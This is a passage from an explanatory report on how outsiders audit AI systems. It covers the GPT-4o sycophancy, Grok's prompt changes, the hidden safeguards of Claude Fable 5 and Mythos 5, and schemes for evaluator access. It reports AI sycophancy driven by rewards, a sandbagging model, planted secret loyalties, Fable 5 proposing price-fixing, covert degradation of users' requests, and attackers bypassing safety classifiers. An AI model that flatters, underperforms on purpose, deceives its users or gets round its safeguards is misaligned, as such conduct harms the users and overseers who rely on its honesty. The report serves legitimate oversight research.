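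OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to training, where it combines several reward signals whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

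OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how an extra signal can reverse a preference. Suppose the old reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total, the honest answer leads by

0.3(1 − w) − 0.7w = 0.3 − w

The flattering answer therefore has the higher total reward once w exceeds 0.3, and at w = 0.4 it leads by 0.1. With β = 0.1 in the earlier formula for reward training, the old reward alone multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 20, while the new total divides them by about 2.7. The old signal still scores both answers as before, but it no longer determines which has the higher total.

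OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test therefore partly measured what training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups was likely to do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had reacted well.

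OpenAI had full access to the weights, the data and the rewards, and still launched the update. An outside auditor with the same access might have done no better. But an auditor who knew only that thumbs-up ratings now counted towards the reward would have had good reason to test for flattery.

Queries could easily have exposed the flattery. Someone who had sent the same 100 poor business plans before and after the update could have counted how often the model praised them. An increase from 20 plans to 50 would have been very unlikely to happen by chance. But the count would not have shown that the reward caused the increase, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and a new system prompt could have had the same effect.

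The repair could even have misled outsiders about the cause, because a system prompt can suppress behaviour that came from training. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and it began restoring the earlier model the next day. Anyone who compared Sunday's replies with Monday's might have seen the improvement and concluded that a bad system prompt had caused the problem.

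The cause of the sycophancy is also uncertain. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer post, OpenAI calls its findings an early assessment and describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may together have caused the problem. Restoring the old model removed all of these changes at once, so the rollback does not show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI could have tested this by repeating the training without that signal, but it reports no such run.

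### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A developer can change a system prompt without retraining the model, so behaviour can shift within hours. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Many users suspected that somebody had tampered with its instructions. Grok told some of them that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject.

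xAI largely confirmed the suspicion in a statement on X the next day. It said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible.

Queries revealed more about the cause here than in the GPT-4o case. The behaviour started abruptly, concerned a single topic and appeared in replies where it was irrelevant, a pattern that fits an inserted instruction better than a new round of training. Grok's own explanation added little evidence, because models often report instructions they were never given. No query could have shown whether the company ordered the change or an employee acted alone, which mattered more to most people than which component had changed.

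xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where anyone can read a file and see when its owner edited it. Outsiders could now check what xAI said the instructions were and compare one version with the next.

On 6 July, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day. Because xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could date both edits, and many blamed the line for Grok's behaviour.

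xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. According to its statement, an update to code upstream of the bot had reintroduced a set of old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, the company explained, they led Grok to match what it found there. xAI said it had identified the responsible wording by running experiments with the instructions.

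The GitHub file helped outsiders find a suspicious change, but they could not tell from it exactly what prompt the bot had received, because other code helped assemble the prompt. The line on GitHub and the reintroduced instructions also encouraged the same behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without the results of xAI's experiments. They could test the different instructions on a Grok model through the API, but they would have to assume that the bot used the same model.

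xAI also stated that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is true of what changed, but the model's training still helped to determine the result. Experiments on refusals show that the choice of model can matter more than the prompt, and a different model might have ignored the same instructions or declined to follow them. A system that starts praising Hitler when it is asked to match a thread's tone depends heavily on nobody giving it that instruction.

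### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 come closer to a controlled experiment, because Anthropic kept the weights the same and varied the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and initially went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones left in place.

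Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic feared that the model's hacking skills would make attacks easier and cheaper. In biology, Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because the model could now help with real research that also has dangerous uses. It also worried that rivals could use distillation to copy the model's abilities and release them without similar safeguards. Anthropic made the classifiers broad so that it could launch sooner.

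As with Fable 5.1, flagged requests went to an Opus model in Anthropic's apps, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, and by default came back as refusals on the API. How often this happened depended on what people asked:

| What Fable 5 was doing | How often its safeguards intervened |
|---|---|
| Running a simulated vending machine business | Never |
| Ordinary use at launch | Under 5% of sessions |
| Coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of trials |
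| Facing simulated attempts at misuse | Over half of conversation transcripts |
| Writing browser exploits in ExploitBench | 407 of 410 episodes |

A figure of under 5% is therefore of little use for interpreting a safety test, because Opus 4.8 may write a large share of the replies in such a test. By contrast, the vending machine test run by the evaluation company Andon Labs measured only the underlying model. In that test, Fable 5 proposed price-fixing to its competitors, and the new classifiers did not intervene.

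The benchmark results follow the same pattern. The two configurations scored almost the same on ordinary software tasks and differed where the classifiers intervened:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
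| Working exploits for Firefox | 88.4% | No separate score; Anthropic expects about the same as Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |

The Terminal-Bench result shows why a fallback system is hard to predict from its parts. If Opus 4.8 had taken over a random 20.9% of the trials and done as well on them as it does on average, Fable 5 would have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%

It scored 84.3%. The flagged tasks may have been the ones where Opus 4.8 is weakest, or it may be hard for a second model to take over mid-task. Chance could also explain the gap, because Anthropic ran 445 trials of Mythos 5, which gives a score like this a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

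Mythos 5's results on the exploit tests show what the model does with the safeguards off, so nearly all of Fable 5's protection on those tests comes from the moderation layer. In the refusal formula, the filter blocks a large share and the model refuses few of the rest. Anthropic tested this protection with an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards. But within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single hacking questions, and after about two more days it could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack. Anyone who extended such a method to whole attacks would get the abilities of Mythos 5, not those of Opus 4.8.

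The system card also reports the effect of the system prompt. With no system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful requests, about the same as Mythos 5's 97.09%. With a near-final version of the prompt for Anthropic's chat app, claude.ai, the rate rose to 98.51%, so harmful responses fell by about half. Refusals of acceptable requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. The classifiers, by contrast, made little difference on this broad set of topics. A company that builds a study app on the API does not get the claude.ai prompt, so the 96.94% figure may describe its app better. Anthropic also relied on the prompt to address most of a decline in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm.

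Fable 5's notices and refusal reasons would have revealed many of the interventions to an outsider. Without them, an outsider would have found a system that was excellent at programming and much less impressive at hacking. A developer could have produced the same combination by removing the hacking skills in training. Only access to Mythos 5 could show that the skills were still there, and ordinary users did not have it.

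Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and the Firefox comparison depends on the company's claim that the classifiers fire consistently on such tasks. The cybersecurity results from June also no longer describe the current product, because Anthropic designed the safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September, to block the same risky exchanges but allow some vulnerability discovery.

### A safeguard that users would not see

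Anthropic's launch post listed three areas for the new safeguards, but the 319-page first version of the system card described a fourth, which covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up distributed training or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would answer such requests itself, but less effectively and without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage.

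The possible methods included modified prompts, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds or adjusts a small set of weights without retraining the whole model. With such fine-tuning, a request could in principle have reached a slightly different model under the same name. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic restricted this work because recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but it also wanted a technical barrier against people who would ignore the terms. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that other developers might build systems with similar risks and weaker safeguards, and that it is uncertain how severe these risks are.

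This explains why Anthropic wanted a restriction, but not why it wanted a hidden one. WinBuzzer (2026) describes a likely advantage of hiding it, although it mistakenly presents distillation as the target. A visible safeguard is easier to probe and may lead to more false alarms while the classifiers improve. Someone trying to evade a visible classifier can reword a request until the notice disappears, whereas a slightly worse reply gives them much less information to guide the rewording.

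Honest researchers have the same difficulty. According to WinBuzzer, researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations. Suppose a university group used Fable 5 to measure how well AI can design training software. If the safeguard intervened, the group would publish a score that was too low and attribute it to the model. Fortune reported that critics also felt a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, called the undisclosed degradation "shockingly hostile".

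Other critics objected to the safeguard's purpose as well as its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a company worried about self-improving AI should stop using its own best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. Making the restriction visible does not address his argument. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

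The critics knew about the safeguard because Anthropic had described it, and queries would have been a poor way to discover it. The safeguard affects 0.03% of ordinary traffic, so an evaluator who drew 3,000 requests at random from that traffic would have had a 41% chance of never triggering it. Requests about training software would have been a much better choice. But if the safeguard lowered the success rate from 60% to 45%, the evaluator would still have needed about 170 tasks with it and 170 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing without it would have required a version of the same model with the safeguard off.

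Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 could have raised suspicion, because Fable 5 was better at nearly all programming but worse at building training pipelines. But it might also just have been less capable at that task. As with the sandbagging model Cedar, the replies alone would not show whether the weakness was deliberate.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard on 9 June 2026, agreed to drop the secrecy the next day, and published a revised system card on 11 June. It apologised for making the wrong trade-off. Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback or refusal as those about hacking and biology. Users and evaluators could then count these interventions, which had previously appeared only as an unexplained drop in quality.

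The revision also removed information that an evaluator might want later. Anthropic's list of changes includes updating the description of the safeguard throughout the card and removing a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier version. Anthropic still mentions that version in a section on model welfare and describes it as changing Claude's capabilities while it ran. It reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures with signs of apparent distress, but that it found no increase in such signs with the version it launched. A user who encountered one of these reasoning failures could easily have taken it for an ordinary flaw in the model.

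Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word that the hidden version is gone. They can confirm that some requests about frontier AI now produce a notice, but they can't confirm that the model answers every request without a notice at its full capability.

### Which changes come to light

People know about these cases because the behaviour was alarming or the developer described what it had done. The cases are good evidence that a hidden part can strongly affect behaviour, but they cannot show how often changing one has that effect. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its post explains why one of them failed. Other changes may have been harmless, or they may have caused problems too small or rare for users to notice.

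The same selection favours changes that leave obvious signs, such as flattery or praise for Hitler, which are easy to recognise in a screenshot. A reward that made a model slightly less likely to express uncertainty, or a prompt that made its advice slightly worse for one group of people, might never lead to an apology or a detailed explanation. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would probably have been such a case if Anthropic had not announced it.

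The developers also supplied the causal explanations, and they had reputations to protect. xAI attributed both incidents to changes around the model, which made the model look better. OpenAI's account was more embarrassing, since the company admitted overruling some of its own testers, but its diagnosis of the reward could still be wrong. Some of these accounts are much harder to check than others. An outsider with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could repeat much of Anthropic's comparison by running the same tests on each. Checking OpenAI's explanation would require the reward signals, the training data and enough computing power to retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-ups.

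## How access levels are defined in proposals, standards and law

Three schemes published in 2026 rank the access that outsiders can have to an AI system, but none mentions reward signals or reward models at any level. An auditor would need to see the reward signals to check OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-4o began to flatter people. The schemes also use the same terms differently, so an evaluator with "grey-box" access may have seen some of the model's activations, or only its system prompt and logs.

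### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an access scheme for evaluators who test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, weapons and similar harms. The scheme has three dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

At the lowest level of model access, the evaluator has no access before release and tests the finished product like any other customer. Filters can hide what the model is able to do, and query limits can leave the evaluator with too few replies for a reliable result.

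The next level is black-box access, which in this scheme includes much more than sending queries. Before release, the evaluator can also test checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training), use a helpful-only version, read the raw chain of thought and switch off the safety classifiers.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data, control how it selects words, and see token probabilities, some activations, and the classifiers' responses to each prompt and output. White-box access also lets them see all activations and gradients, test the classifiers directly, and fine-tune the model with a custom loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise).

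Token probabilities can save an evaluator many queries. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses 70% of the time. An evaluator who asks 100 times can estimate that rate with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the model answers with a single letter and no written reasoning, an evaluator who can see that letter's log probability needs only one query. The log probability is about −0.357, and e^−0.357 is 0.70.

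The information dimension covers training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results and safeguards. For each, the scheme distinguishes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For training data, minimal disclosure means the developer says which topics it included and excluded. Substantial disclosure also covers how much of the data has both dangerous and legitimate uses. Comprehensive disclosure adds a detailed breakdown and controlled searches of the data.

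Evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period can delay the release, though, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

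| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, control of sampling, log probabilities, classifier responses | All activations, gradients and logits; custom loss functions; direct access to classifiers |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
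| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
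| When it may suit | Minor updates, models with low systemic risk | Releases with significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the results, or cases where secure tools make it practical |

With AL1 access, an evaluator could tell apart the two study apps that refuse the same questions by switching off the classifiers. The evaluator could also measure how much a filter adds by sending blocked requests to the unfiltered model. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs, although the developer lets them test the parts separately.

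AL2 would have helped with the sandbagging model Cedar, which Taylor and colleagues' blue team identified only when they could fine-tune it.

A secret loyalty would be harder to find at AL2, because that level gives no information about the training data beyond a list of topics. Lamerton and Roger found planted conversations by drawing examples from the training data, and a list of topics would not have contained them. Even AL3 might not allow evaluators to draw examples. Charnock and colleagues count controlled searches of the data as comprehensive disclosure, but their summary of AL3 includes only a detailed breakdown of the contents and an explanation of how the developer selected them.

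They suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, for example because token probabilities reduce the number of queries needed. But they do not think the dimensions can generally replace one another. Goyal, Cen and Ho's lie-detection experiment supports this view, since more transcripts made up for a missing hidden layer on some models but not on Qwen.

### Levels of confidence

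The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* resemble access levels, but Brundage and colleagues define them by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The audits cover the whole company as well as its models.

At AAL-1, an auditor typically spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor can query several versions, read the chain of thought, switch off classifiers and interview key staff about governance, but relies heavily on the company's statements, for example that the classifiers are off. AAL-2 takes months and adds grey-box access, parts of the training data and wider interviews with staff from safety, security, policy and product teams. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get.

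AAL-3 requires white-box access, the full training data and the authority to examine any system, process or decision over several years. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced company, through tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

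An evaluation at AL2 may therefore fall short of AAL-2, because it could last only four weeks and include no interviews or training data. The two schemes also differ on logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its word probabilities. AAL-1 includes them in black-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. The field had not settled its terms, since even two papers that appeared in the same month and share two authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, defined them differently.

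### Grey-box access without a single activation

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines the same three terms for investigators working after an incident. In its example, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the assistant's database, a malicious prompt, a model update or a weak check on transactions.

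The firm has grey-box access. It has the logs, system prompts, database and records of the assistant's actions, but not the weights or training data. It can replay the incident with the parts it controls. The model's provider has white-box access and can test whether poisoned training data caused the incident. An outside regulator has black-box access and must work from inputs, outputs and whatever the firm and provider choose to share.

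The company behind the student's study app would also have grey-box access in this sense. Its logs might contain the stop reason "refusal", which would show that Anthropic's classifier had blocked the captopril question. An evaluator with grey-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it might know exactly how likely the model is to answer such questions but have no record of what happened to this one.

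Sources also differ on what level of access regulators have. Vadlamani and colleagues say regulators typically have grey-box or white-box access, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the regulator as the typical black-box investigator. Both can be right, because a regulator with the power to demand documents has much more access than one who is called in after an incident and gets no cooperation.

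A pre-release evaluator can rerun a test, but an investigator also needs evidence of a past failure, which even full access to the current system may not provide. Activations and the exact text the model received may exist only briefly, and a provider can update the model before anyone tries to reproduce the failure.

### Which level opens which part

The next table compares the three schemes. "No level" means that no level names the part, although a broad power might still cover it.

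| Hidden part | Charnock's access levels | Brundage's assurance levels | Forensic access levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | No level | No level | No level |
| Training data | AL1: topics; AL3: detailed contents | AAL-2: parts of it; AAL-3: all of it | White-box |
| System prompt | AL1 | No level | Grey-box |
| Moderation layer | AL1: switch it off; AL2: see its responses; AL3: test it directly | AAL-1: switch it off; AAL-2: remove and examine it | No level |
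| Rules for fallback and routing | No level | No level | Grey-box, if they count as orchestration settings |
| Weights | AL3: full use of the internals, but not necessarily a copy | AAL-3 | White-box |

Some of these gaps matter less than others. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts and routing rules among the things auditors may need, but don't assign them to a level. An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything, including a reward model. White-box access in the forensic scheme covers the pipeline that produced the model, which presumably includes a reward model. AL3 lists specific items, and a developer could grant access to all of them while withholding the reward model. An auditor who wanted to know whether thumbs-up ratings counted towards the reward would have to request that information separately.

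The schemes also classify fine-tuning and helpful-only models differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box if the evaluator supplies only the data and white-box if the evaluator also chooses the loss function. They put helpful-only models at the lowest level, although such a model can be more dangerous if misused than a list of activations. The levels therefore rank access by how much of a model's internals an evaluator sees, and someone assessing the security risk would need a different ranking.

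### "Sufficient" and "appropriate"

AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations rather than defining access levels. These conditions include enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. Charnock and colleagues report that the standard also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, earlier test results and known vulnerabilities, and letting them fine-tune the model if customers can.

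This approach fits the evidence that different audits need different kinds of access. A test for unequal treatment of two groups may need only more outputs, while a test for sandbagging may need fine-tuning. But it is hard for outsiders to check whether access is "sufficient". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies AEF-1 to documented evaluation projects, but judges their access from observable signs because the contract terms were not public. It also notes that the standard, written for third-party tests of developers' systems, fits some of those projects imperfectly.

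The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses the word "appropriate". Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues describe the Code, signatories must give external evaluators appropriate access, information and time, and what is appropriate can follow any of three standards:

- "best practice", which means what model providers accept as the techniques that best assess and reduce systemic risk;
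- "the state of the art", which means the forefront of research, governance and technology;
- "more innovative" methods that go further still.

Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the match is their own interpretation. The Code requires access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought, for external monitoring after release. They infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. A developer could challenge this step in the match by arguing that an unreleased model is a bigger secret.

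The first standard also depends on what developers already do, so if they all gave evaluators very little access, they could argue that this was best practice. The Code is more specific about time and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also says evaluators should receive training data where the risk and method call for it, but Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

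### What the law requires

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers that do not depend on the Code. Under Article 92, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to assess whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

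Article 92 does not name weights or reward models, though "other technical means" could cover them. The Act's documentation rules come closest to addressing the reward model. They require providers to record what they designed the model to optimise for and to give this record to the Commission's AI Office on request. Such a record might have mentioned thumbs-up ratings, but it would not let anyone test the reward model. These powers belong to the Commission, so an independent auditor cannot use them without being appointed.

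The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A duty to hire an auditor does not by itself require a developer to open a particular part of the system. For example, an auditor could use logs and code to check whether a company runs a classifier on every request, as it promised, without seeing the weights.

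California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to say how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use outside evaluators or to grant any particular level of access.

### Why developers hesitate

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise. But it describes them as a complement to internal assessments, to be used "where appropriate". Developers have several reasons to keep the decision about when to use outside assessments for themselves.

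One risk of greater access is the loss of trade secrets. Token probabilities once revealed the width of OpenAI's models, and gradients could reveal more. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Another risk is misuse. A dishonest evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Leaked notes on how to get past a classifier would help attackers, and so would leaked transcripts of tests involving dangerous biological information. Developers also have to protect the weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without the provider's filters.

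The more ordinary problem is staff time. Employees have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a launch, when the people who know the system are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms such as AEF-1, so that each evaluation does not need a new negotiation.

They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This is a weak argument for AL3, since a company may volunteer because it can limit what the assessors see. Their case for AL2 is better because developers have offered fine-tuning, token probabilities and control of sampling before. But developers offered these separately, and some have since withdrawn or restricted token probabilities to protect their secrets.

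### Interfaces, rooms and enclaves

Structured access is the usual answer to the security objections. The developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers and lets the evaluator run certain analyses through a controlled interface, so the developer can limit what data leaves. For example, the evaluator could send a linear probe and 1,000 prompts, and the server could return 1,000 scores without releasing any activations.

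This protection restricts what the evaluator can investigate. A fixed menu of analyses works better for answering a known question than for finding an unknown flaw, and the evaluator has to trust that the server runs the right model. If the interface instead returns all the activations, the evaluator can explore freely but could also learn much of what the developer wanted to hide.

For documents and training data, a secure room may work better. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a small "clean team" reads confidential files in an isolated environment and stays out of decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. An AI company could share its reward data the same way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists measures such as company-managed devices, background checks, time-limited sessions and activity logs for evaluators who work inside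 a developer.

But these measures can expose the evaluator to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) makes a similar case for protecting evaluators' privacy. If a developer's logs record every test question, the company could train its next model to pass the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests. This is hard to combine with full activity logs on a company laptop.

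A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Both sides first check a signed record of the program that will run. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on, such as a score.

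OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small, non-production systems. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, have similar scaling problems.

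According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing institute AVERI, complains that rules on AI audits require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to require deep access through tools such as enclaves. An enclave works best when both sides can agree in advance on what to compute. An auditor who wants to browse the training data for something odd, or ask an engineer why thumbs-up ratings became part of the reward, still needs in-person access under a non-disclosure agreement.

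## What outside evaluators have been given since 2025

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access OpenAI gives outside testers, who sign non-disclosure agreements. For GPT-5, this access depended on the risk they were testing. Groups that worked on hacking and biology received the model both with and without its safety mitigations. Several other groups could read its chain of thought, which let them look for cases where the model hid its abilities. A panel of experts tried their own biology scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how useful its guidance was.

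Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests rather than repeat them. The tests examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model into a serious biological or hacking threat, which few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to find out. OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and shared its methods and test transcripts with the reviewers over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. A review like this can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still depend on the developer for the results.

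Time is often the tightest limit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites a disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

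The table lists evaluations from 2025 and 2026. A dash means that the access is unconfirmed, not that the developer refused it.

| Evaluator and subject | Time | Version of the model | Reasoning or records | Other inside information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs and the US and UK government institutes, OpenAI o3 (2025) | – | Early checkpoints; launch candidates | – | – | OpenAI reports some findings in system cards |
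| Hacking and biology testers, GPT-5 (2025) | – | Early checkpoints; safeguards on and off | – | Some of OpenAI's test results | After OpenAI's approval |
| Several other groups, GPT-5 (2025) | – | Early checkpoints | Chain of thought | Some of OpenAI's test results | After OpenAI's approval |
| Biology experts, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | – | Helpful-only | – | – | Results in system cards |
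| Reviewers of gpt-oss (2025) | Several weeks | None; they reviewed OpenAI's tests | Test transcripts | Fine-tuning method | OpenAI listed the advice it adopted |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 4 business days | Before release | – | – | SecureBio disclosed its working conditions |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | – | – | – | – | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face breach (2026) | 6 days on site | None; they studied a past event | Agents' messages and reasoning | – | With redactions by OpenAI |
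| METR, speed of AI development at Anthropic (2026) | – | Benchmark scores of unreleased models | – | Internal data, staff interviews | With heavy redactions by Anthropic |

The first row comes from OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). METR, which appears in three of the other rows, is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR's assessment of Opus 5.5 covered only whether the model could speed up AI research. The assessment is therefore no evidence about whether the model follows its developer's intentions. None of the rows mentions activations.

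OpenAI's agreements also restrict what testers can publish. The extracts it has released treat unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential, and require testers to get written approval before they publish. One extract exempts only results from the version that the public can use. A tester bound by it would need permission to report what the same model does with its safeguards off.

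OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published reports after such a review. Those reports show that testers can get approval, but not how often OpenAI withheld it or whether anyone softened a draft to get it.

OpenAI offers to pay its testers and says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

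### Testing with the safeguards off

Testing a model without its classifiers measures the model rather than the product. OpenAI (2026) makes this point about outside hacking tests, some of which deliberately lower the safeguards to measure underlying ability. Tests with lowered safeguards help a developer decide how strong the safeguards must be and indicate what a thief could do with stolen weights, but they are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT users get help with an attack.

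A test through the public product has the opposite weakness. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran such a test, looking for a way past the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. The time it took to find one was evidence of how strong Anthropic's safeguards were. If the institute had found none, it would have learned little about what the model could do without those safeguards.

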